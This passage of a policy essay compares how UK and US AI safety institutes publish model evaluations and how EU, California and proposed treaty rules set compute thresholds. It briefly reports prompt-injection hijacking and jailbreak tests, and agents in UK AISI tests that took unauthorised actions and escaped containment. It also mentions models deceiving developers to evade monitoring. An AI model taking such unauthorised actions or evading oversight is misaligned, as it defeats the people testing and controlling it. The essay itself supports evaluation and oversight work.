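The last column matters because a developer that can review a text might also soften it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described one protection, which it calls preregistration. Before it receives a model, the institute writes down its methods and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Its research directors and outside advisers then review the plan. This makes it harder for anyone to change the test after an unwelcome result, but it does not stop a developer from asking for gentler wording.

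OpenAI responded publicly to the December findings, saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. This response does not show whether OpenAI saw the findings in draft.

### More than 40 American evaluations and a few public reports

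The American centre, CAISI, had a similar range of partners. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which brought the total to five developers (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). CAISI could test models before and after release, and experts from other parts of government could take part. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

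CAISI did not say in its announcement how many of these evaluations it had published. At least four reports are public: the two joint ones from 2024, one on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one that NIST published on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. Even if twice as many were public, at least four-fifths of the evaluations would have stayed private. This proportion is rough because one report can cover several models and CAISI did not explain how it counts evaluations.

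The two reports that CAISI issued alone were about Chinese models already available to the public, which it could test without promising anyone confidentiality. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. As a result, CAISI was apparently less likely to publish a report on the models of a developer that cooperated with the American government than on those of a Chinese developer that had no agreement.

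Secrecy about an unreleased model is easy to justify because even its name may be confidential, but that reason largely stops applying once the model goes on sale.

The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation shows how much CAISI could disclose when it chose to. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

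- In software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was largest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Testers tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions in the middle of a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as the American frontier models.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
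- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, across 13 benchmarks.

The 8% figure measures resistance to one common technique, so it does not show that the American models were secure. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested when experts had enough time. The cost figure is also easy to misread. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if one model costs 35% less than another, the other costs about 54% more.

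Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful in its own report. MeriTalk quotes the report as saying that its measurements had known "methodological limitations", and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior to any other. Readers could compare Lutnick's claim with the testers' caveats because CAISI had published both its results and their limitations.

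### The instruction of June 2026

About a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented it, according to unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

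The story links the instruction to growing alarm about models that can carry out cyber-attacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted security to count for more in testing. But some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control evaluations. They were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that the whole administration was "working closely together".

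The AI developer OpenAI supported CAISI, speaking to officials about preserving its power and publicly calling for it to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models.

Officials had also removed CAISI's announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that the White House had instructed CAISI to remove it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal to the Commerce Department and says the department gave no explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since the department runs the website and could have acted on White House instructions.

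Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still evaluating frontier models and doing research. But the public could no longer see the results.

The halt also had at least one exception. In July, after the instruction, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that required a working attack on a piece of software, the leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Perhaps officials allowed this because the developer was Chinese, or because UK AISI could have published the work anyway. Either way, they let CAISI disclose how well American models did on dangerous cyber tasks when the comparison favoured the United States.

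On 3 August, the White House announced that the testing framework was complete, which weakened the case for the halt if it was only meant to last while officials implemented the order. That same month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark had appeared in October, but this did not mean that government evaluation reports had resumed. FedScoop describes the benchmark as a test developed in partnership with the centre, with results that Scale released.

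By then the centre had been renamed CAISI, and its role had become less certain. It had lost one director within days of his appointment in April and the next after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in as director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

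The American centre had less money than UK AISI. The Associated Press puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes part of a government loan, and estimates that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The American centre would probably have published less than UK AISI even without any instruction to stop, but a small budget does not explain withholding reports that were already written.

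### Whether publication costs a government access

Since testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes what a government publishes can refuse to supply its next model. This gives officials a plausible reason for discretion. A company could lose customers over a report on a failed safeguard, and if it expects such a report, it may offer less access or a shorter test. An institute that publishes more might therefore learn less from its tests.

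One recent case could fit this prediction. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, after the institute disclosed that an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, was responsible for most of the unauthorised actions in its July tests. But the order of events does not establish that publicity was the reason. The same disclosure showed that UK AISI had failed to contain the agents it was testing, so a developer might have worried about security as much as publicity. The new American review could also have affected Anthropic's timetable.

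OpenAI, however, kept cooperating after UK AISI attributed two of the unauthorised actions in July to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own public account, OpenAI put part of the responsibility on the test design, noting that the testers had switched on live internet access without explicitly telling the agents how they could use it. UK AISI had itself identified this as a possible cause. It published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra in September, and by December it had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

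Other developers also strengthened their ties with UK AISI while it was publishing results. Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with the institute in December 2025, a week before the Trends Report came out. Microsoft signed a new partnership, which included work on testing high-risk capabilities, on 5 May 2026, a few weeks after the Mythos Preview report. Both companies could see that UK AISI published results, and by May they could also see that it named models. Their agreements may limit what it can say about their own models.

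In return, developers get expensive security work for free when an institute spends seven hours finding a new way past a model's safeguards and then explains it to them. Transformer observes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The companies were therefore willing to publish some of UK AISI's findings themselves. A developer might accept an embarrassing report in exchange for this help, especially if it expects its competitors to receive similar reports.

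There is little evidence from the United States that secrecy helps the government gain access to models. OpenAI was the subject of a joint public report in 2024 and still campaigned in 2026 for a stronger CAISI. The five developers known to have agreements all signed before the June halt, and no other developer is known to have joined because of it. However, three of the five signed when CAISI had apparently not published a report on an unreleased American model for well over a year, so they may have expected that reports on their models would not be published either. The agreements' terms on publication would be better evidence than the signatures.

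On balance, the British experience suggests that naming models and reporting bad results does not generally drive developers away. But the evidence comes from a handful of large companies, and only OpenAI clearly kept cooperating after more than one awkward report. It also excludes evaluations that UK AISI never published. If the institute keeps its most damaging findings private to preserve access, outsiders would still see good relations and a steady flow of reports.

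### Influence without a legal threshold

Neither institute's results are known to have changed a legal threshold, whether for training compute or for capability.

The British government did not present the Trends Report as a basis for a legal threshold. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the government expects the findings to inform policy, but it describes an approach in which existing regulators respond to how people use AI, without rigid rules that apply to every case. UK AISI also works on capability thresholds, but the thresholds it uses to interpret its tests have no legal force over developers.

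After the Zero Energy tests, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, urged them to review their risk assessments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its advice included disconnecting services that do not need the internet and fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The centre also warned that the tests did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. TRT Haber reports that the Prime Minister had received the findings before saying, the day before their publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. The tests may have influenced that statement, but it did not set a threshold.

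CAISI's results seem to have had less influence even inside the government. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June, but that its findings had little effect on the outcome. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to heed them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House Science Committee took up in June, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but would not give it the power to set thresholds.

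The NSA's classified cyber threshold is the only rule that American test results could have directly shaped. The executive order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role, and CAISI had years of results from the leading developers, so the NSA may well have used those results. Nobody outside the government can check whether it did, because the threshold and most of CAISI's results are secret.

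## The European Union and California: public compute thresholds, confidential files

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) set public compute thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively, above which special rules apply to an AI model. A developer can therefore work out before training whether the law will apply, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified cyber threshold. But much of what developers tell the authorities about particular models is confidential, so outsiders lack evidence they would need to judge whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

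### The European presumption

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI for models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, point out that the Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve and is not tied to a fixed level of danger.

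The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against theft and attack. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction), developers are expected to know early whether they will reach it, because they allocate the compute for a large training run in advance. Erben and colleagues recommend notices when the developer settles that allocation, when training ends, and when the model is final. The first notice would give officials time to prepare, but it could include little about the model's abilities because the model would not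 yet exist.

Article 52 does not require anyone to publish these notices. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that publishing the expected compute would help outsiders predict what a model can do, but could also help competitors estimate its costs and performance. The training dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability should roughly fit together, so anyone who has these figures can check them against each other and ask about any mismatch. The AI Office could do this if it asked developers for all four.

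### Rebuttal, designation and the public list

A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notice that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tie these arguments to what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Test results are therefore the natural evidence. The Commission must reject arguments that do not persuade it, and the model then stays in the systemic-risk class.

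In the calibration example, the developer of the mid-sized model could submit the model's score of 54% beside the larger model's 74% to show that its model is well behind the best. But weak elicitation would lower the model's score and so help the developer's case. The Commission would therefore need to know how the developer ran the test, and preferably repeat it, before accepting the result.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. Besides test scores, the criteria in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

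Designation could cover the distilled model from the same example, which scored 72% but used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer might also have to report it, because the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But a developer below the threshold may not realise that its model qualifies, or may prefer not to ask whether it does.

To apply the capability test directly, officials need a way to measure which models are the most advanced. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes applying principal components analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many related scores into a few underlying measures, to scores on a diverse set of existing benchmarks. Officials could then use the result, instead of compute, to decide which models legally count as having high-impact capabilities.

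Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. It sets no date for the first list, and the Commission must still protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The list does not have to include scores or reasons. If outside researchers estimated that a model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but the model was not on the list, they could not tell whether their estimate was wrong, the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, or it had left the name out to protect a secret.

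### What the AI Office can see

Most of the developers concerned have signed the EU's code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. One of the code's three chapters, Safety and Security, is relevant only to the few companies with models in the systemic-risk class, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

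Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on each model and a safety framework that explains how the signatory assesses and limits risk. It has to publish summaries of these documents only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. A published summary of a model report describes the results of the risk assessment in general terms. The public might therefore learn that a developer had tested whether a model could help with cyber-attacks and found the risk acceptable, but not what the model scored.

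*Article 92* lets the AI Office have a model tested to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the developer has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from a model already in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it requests access, it must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. This puts the AI Office in a much stronger position than UK AISI and CAISI, which depend on a developer's consent.

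The Commission set out the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The Commission can ask for every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. This may include the source code, the weights, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, which would amount to white-box testing.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests, which protects the test questions. Such an order is simpler to arrange than a secure enclave, which would protect the questions with encryption. But if the model stays on the developer's own machines, officials may find it hard to confirm that nobody kept a copy of the questions.

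When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers often hire them. A developer may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

Article 92 is weaker for models below the threshold because the power to investigate systemic risks covers only models already classified as having systemic risk. To test the distilled model, the AI Office would probably have to rely on the other ground and argue that it was checking whether the developer had failed to notify. Otherwise it would first need enough evidence from other sources to designate the model. Officials who rarely test models below the threshold will also have little evidence that it is too high.

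### The confidentiality duty and its exceptions

Article 78 of the Act imposes a duty to protect what officials learn. *Recital 167*, in the European Commission's text, explains that this duty applies to all parties involved in carrying out the Act. They should protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, classified information, and the effective implementation of the Act. A test task that a developer has never seen could qualify for protection because publishing it would spoil later evaluations.

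Developers can abuse a duty this broad by labelling too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secrecy claims as a real challenge for enforcement. The July regulation gives the Commission some defence against this once it has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can then require a company to identify each secret, justify the claim document by document, and supply a redacted version with a short description of each deletion. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

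The Commission can also disclose information from such proceedings because of an "overriding interest", even if the information is confidential. It first tells the company what it intends to disclose and gives it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a decision that gives reasons and sets a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the company of the decision.

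This exception is narrower than it looks. The regulation does not define an overriding interest, and the recital on confidentiality is mainly about giving an accused company the documents it needs to defend itself. In most cases, only the company's outside lawyers and experts see the full file, and they may not pass it on. The provision also covers information the Commission obtained for penalty proceedings. If the AI Office evaluates a model, finds a worrying capability and settles the matter with the developer, the exception apparently gives the office no basis for publishing the finding.

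### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

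The Commission had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since the previous year, and it called these its "first tool of choice". From August, it expected to continue and perhaps intensify them, and to use its new powers where dialogue was not sufficient. This is a sensible way to get information quickly, since a company may explain more in a meeting than in a legal dispute. But the public may see very little enforcement even if the AI Office is busy.

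Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to announce that it has requested access to a model or to publish what an evaluation finds. A lack of news about evaluations is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. The Commission could make the policy easier to judge, without identifying any model, by publishing a yearly count of dialogues, access requests and evaluations.

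### Whether to raise the European threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, mainly to keep the regulator's workload manageable. They think that 10^25 captures too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably do not pose systemic risks, and that a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which it can examine properly. They wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the editors stress that the views are not the Commission's.

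The recommendation is reasonable if the aim is to follow the frontier. But Erben and colleagues do not base 10^26 on a test showing that danger begins there. They acknowledge that there is no clear answer to where the line should be, that 10^25 may be reasonable for some purposes, and that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is still poorly understood. They add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

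A compute threshold has to rise to follow the frontier, but fall to track a fixed level of danger. One of their proposals would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would start at 10^26. They report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the threshold would reach 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 after a year. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold in that year, a threshold that also started at 10^26 but tracked a fixed capability would fall to 10^25, 40 to 50 times lower.

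The text of Article 51 supports both raising and lowering the thresholds. They are meant to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising them as the frontier advances. But the article's examples of relevant developments include "algorithmic improvements", which suggest lowering them. Erben and colleagues give two more reasons to raise them: the regulator has limited capacity, and society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once dangerous.

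Raising the threshold would also have a drawback that a comparison with older models does not show. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could match one that would have needed about 3 × 10^27 in 2024. Under a threshold of 10^26, the newer model would no longer be legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues respond that the threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models below it. The Commission does have that power, but it would first have to find those models.

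In the EU, a developer that crosses the compute threshold takes on the full set of duties unless the Commission accepts its rebuttal. The case for a higher threshold is therefore stronger than under a two-stage rule. The Commission could also reduce the burden by deciding rebuttals quickly and publishing the general grounds on which it accepts them.

*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that a compute threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another, and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The objection is more to using compute as the measure than to the number chosen, so raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would not answer it. The Act partly answers it through designation and the direct test of capability, if officials use them.

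The threshold in Article 51, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, is still 10^25. That version incorporates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended other parts of the Act that month.

### From a confidential finding to a new European threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" through delegated acts, which are legal acts it adopts under powers given to it by the EU's legislators. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act but do not have to pass a new law. The Commission has said it could change the value or add thresholds. It might, for instance, set a separate threshold for models trained on biological data, as the Biden administration did.

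The Commission's duty to adjust the threshold is hard to enforce. As Ansari notes, the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. The Act also sets no timetable, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it captures, how capable recent models are, and how fast efficiency is improving.

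Suppose the AI Office evaluates several models under Article 92 and finds that dangerous cyber abilities appear at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The confidentiality duty would prevent officials from publishing a particular developer's results, but probably not from relying on them to choose a threshold. Article 51 does not require the evidence for an amendment to be public. Article 92 does not mention setting thresholds as a purpose of evaluations, but an investigation of systemic risks would produce the scores anyway.

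The Commission would have to give reasons in public, since EU law requires legal acts to state their reasons. But these can be general. The July regulation justifies its rules on access to models in a single sentence that cites legal certainty and proportionality. A delegated act could refer to recent evaluations and better algorithms without naming a model, a score or a safety margin. Readers would know that the threshold had moved and roughly why, but they could not check the calculation.

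### California's threshold and its reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

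Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute figure alone. A developer cannot use test results to rebut the classification, and the state cannot designate a model below the figure, even a dangerous one. The law would therefore cover the hypothetical mid-sized model but not the distilled one, even though the distilled model scored higher.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Each large company therefore sets its own capability thresholds, although the state sets the compute threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death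 or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details that affect public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as release, so a confidential government test does not by itself trigger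 a public report.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

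| Information | Who receives it | What the law requires the state to report | Can officials pass it to other agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for a released model | The public, in summary | Nothing, since the developer publishes it | It is already public |
| Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in summary | Nothing | The law does not provide for it |
| Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised, combined information every year | Yes, including to the Legislature and the federal government |
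| Employees' warnings | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Anonymised, combined information every year on those the Attorney General reviews | Yes, including to the Legislature and the federal government |

The yearly incident report will not reveal much about test results. Most incidents it covers involve death, injury or some other harm that has already occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but this does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A model could therefore score far above a company's own danger threshold without producing a reportable incident. Officials may also have to leave out a good deal to keep the incidents anonymous, because only a few companies meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

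SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test a model or demand access to one. Officials receive only the developer's account of its own assessment. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, which is small compared with the maximum European fine.

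### Why California's confidential evidence may not reach the threshold

The Department of Technology, a different state agency, must report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, with recommendations on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department cannot change the 10^26 threshold itself; only a new law can do that.

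A confidential finding could take a long time to affect SB 53, if it ever did. Suppose a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary reporting that an internal model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can help amateurs make a biological weapon. SB 53 does not require the Office to share the finding with the Department of Technology. The provision on passing information to other agencies covers incident reports and employees' warnings, not these summaries. The Office might decide that someone at the Department had a need to know, but the law appears to restrict access to the Office's own staff.

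Gaps in the evidence also make the threshold hard to correct. Finding that a model just above 10^26 is dangerous suggests that the threshold may be too high, but the most direct proof would be a dangerous model below it. SB 53 does not require developers to send risk summaries for models below the threshold. It only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving those models, and a company that has never crossed the threshold is not a frontier developer.

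The Department must explain its decisions more fully than the European Commission might. It must take into account scientific developments, advice from academics, industry and the open-source community, and similar thresholds elsewhere. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over a capability score. They also make it awkward to justify a number with results that outsiders cannot see. The Legislature has no similar obligation. The 16 findings at the start of SB 53 give California's reasons for wanting more transparency, but not for setting the threshold at 10^26.

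The Department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. For the first review, California has no public federal number to copy, because the earlier federal compute threshold is gone and the NSA's cyber threshold is classified and comes from an executive order. Legislators probably did not foresee this. California could follow the European Union, but it would have to lower its threshold tenfold, to a figure that advisers in Europe want to raise.

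Federal secrecy could also reduce the information California receives. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a confidentiality agreement barred a company from disclosing federal test results, the company might argue that it could leave them out of its public report and its summaries to the state. It is unclear whether the current federal agreements contain such a clause, because the government has withheld the framework and has not published the agreements.

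## Proposals for an international testing body

An international testing body would serve several governments at once, some of them rivals, whereas a national institute gives its results to one. The governments would rely on the international body's results to decide whether to change a limit on AI development. No treaty has created such a body, but several researchers have proposed one.

When several governments see the results, a test score can reveal one member's lead to another. Suppose two countries each train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the body reports that one model scores 30% on its cyber tasks and the other 50%. In the invented calibration example, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 20 percentage points. The trailing country would then know that its rival's methods improve the score about as much as ten times more compute would, and it would have a reason to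 steal them.

Members can also learn from a detailed finding how to build what the agreement forbids. If the testers explain that the better model scored higher because of a new training technique, any government that reads the explanation can use the technique in a secret project.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades.

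The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public.

Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy and appoints a director-general. The director-general heads the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks AI chips, monitors training and tests models.

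Approval would be intrusive, because the technical body must have access to all the training code and data before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the facility, and either side can refuse. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. But Chinese inspectors would still check an American developer's code for unapproved techniques, and no rule could prevent them from remembering what the code does.

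### Who may move the limits, and on what evidence

The technical body can propose a new threshold, and either council member can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Suppose the director-general finds test results alarming and lowers the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 on 1 March. If either the United States or China objects, the limit returns to 10^24 on 31 March.

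Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But the requirement also makes it harder to tighten a limit that has become too lenient. Better algorithms loosen a fixed threshold every year, so a government that wants looser limits only has to block any reduction. Members outside the council have no vote, but they can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

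The evidence for a change would come partly from tests under Article XIII, under which the technical body may test models from declared training runs to learn what capabilities developers can reach with different amounts of compute. It may run these tests at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues also want the body to follow progress in elicitation.

The draft would leave the director-general to judge when the evidence was strong enough to change a threshold. It sets no danger score or safety margin, and no test result changes a threshold automatically. The evidence would also come from a narrow range of models, because nearly all new ones would have used less than 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could see capability rising at the permitted scale, which is a reason to lower the limit, but it would have much less evidence about whether a higher limit was safe.

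### What each member would see

Most members would learn little from these tests. The technical body may, but need not, tell them which tests it ran and summarize the results. Members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. The director-general can release more detail to members or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. It is unclear whether a serious but limited finding, such as that a model can break into hospital networks, would meet that standard.

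The United States and China would see far more, because under Article X the technical body gives both of them everything it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance, and may not filter or withhold any of it. Both would therefore see the scores of 30% and 50%. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect each side to insist on checking the other's compliance itself.

Under the draft, developers must give the technical body copies of a monitored model on request. If those copies count as information relevant to compliance, Article X requires the body to pass them to both powers, but Article XIII denies members access to other countries' models. The negotiators would have to decide which article prevails.

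The draft's ban on research could also limit what test reports contain. It restricts work on training methods that would greatly increase capability or reduce the compute needed, and it forbids members to share or publish prohibited research. A report explaining why one model was unusually efficient might fall under that ban, even if the testers wrote it to justify a lower threshold.

### The reason for starting low, and the costs

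Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose compute for the same timing reason as earlier lawmakers. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They expected models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

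DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the rate cited in the draft, a permitted run could match its performance after one year. The research ban is meant to slow these gains, but the draft predicts that some will continue anyway.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement has substantial drawbacks. The world would give up beneficial uses of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak sensitive information. Governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They also acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that there is no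 political will for the agreement.

### Thresholds in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Belfield, whose proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is not among the eight, treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

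| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence, monitoring or extra scrutiny above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
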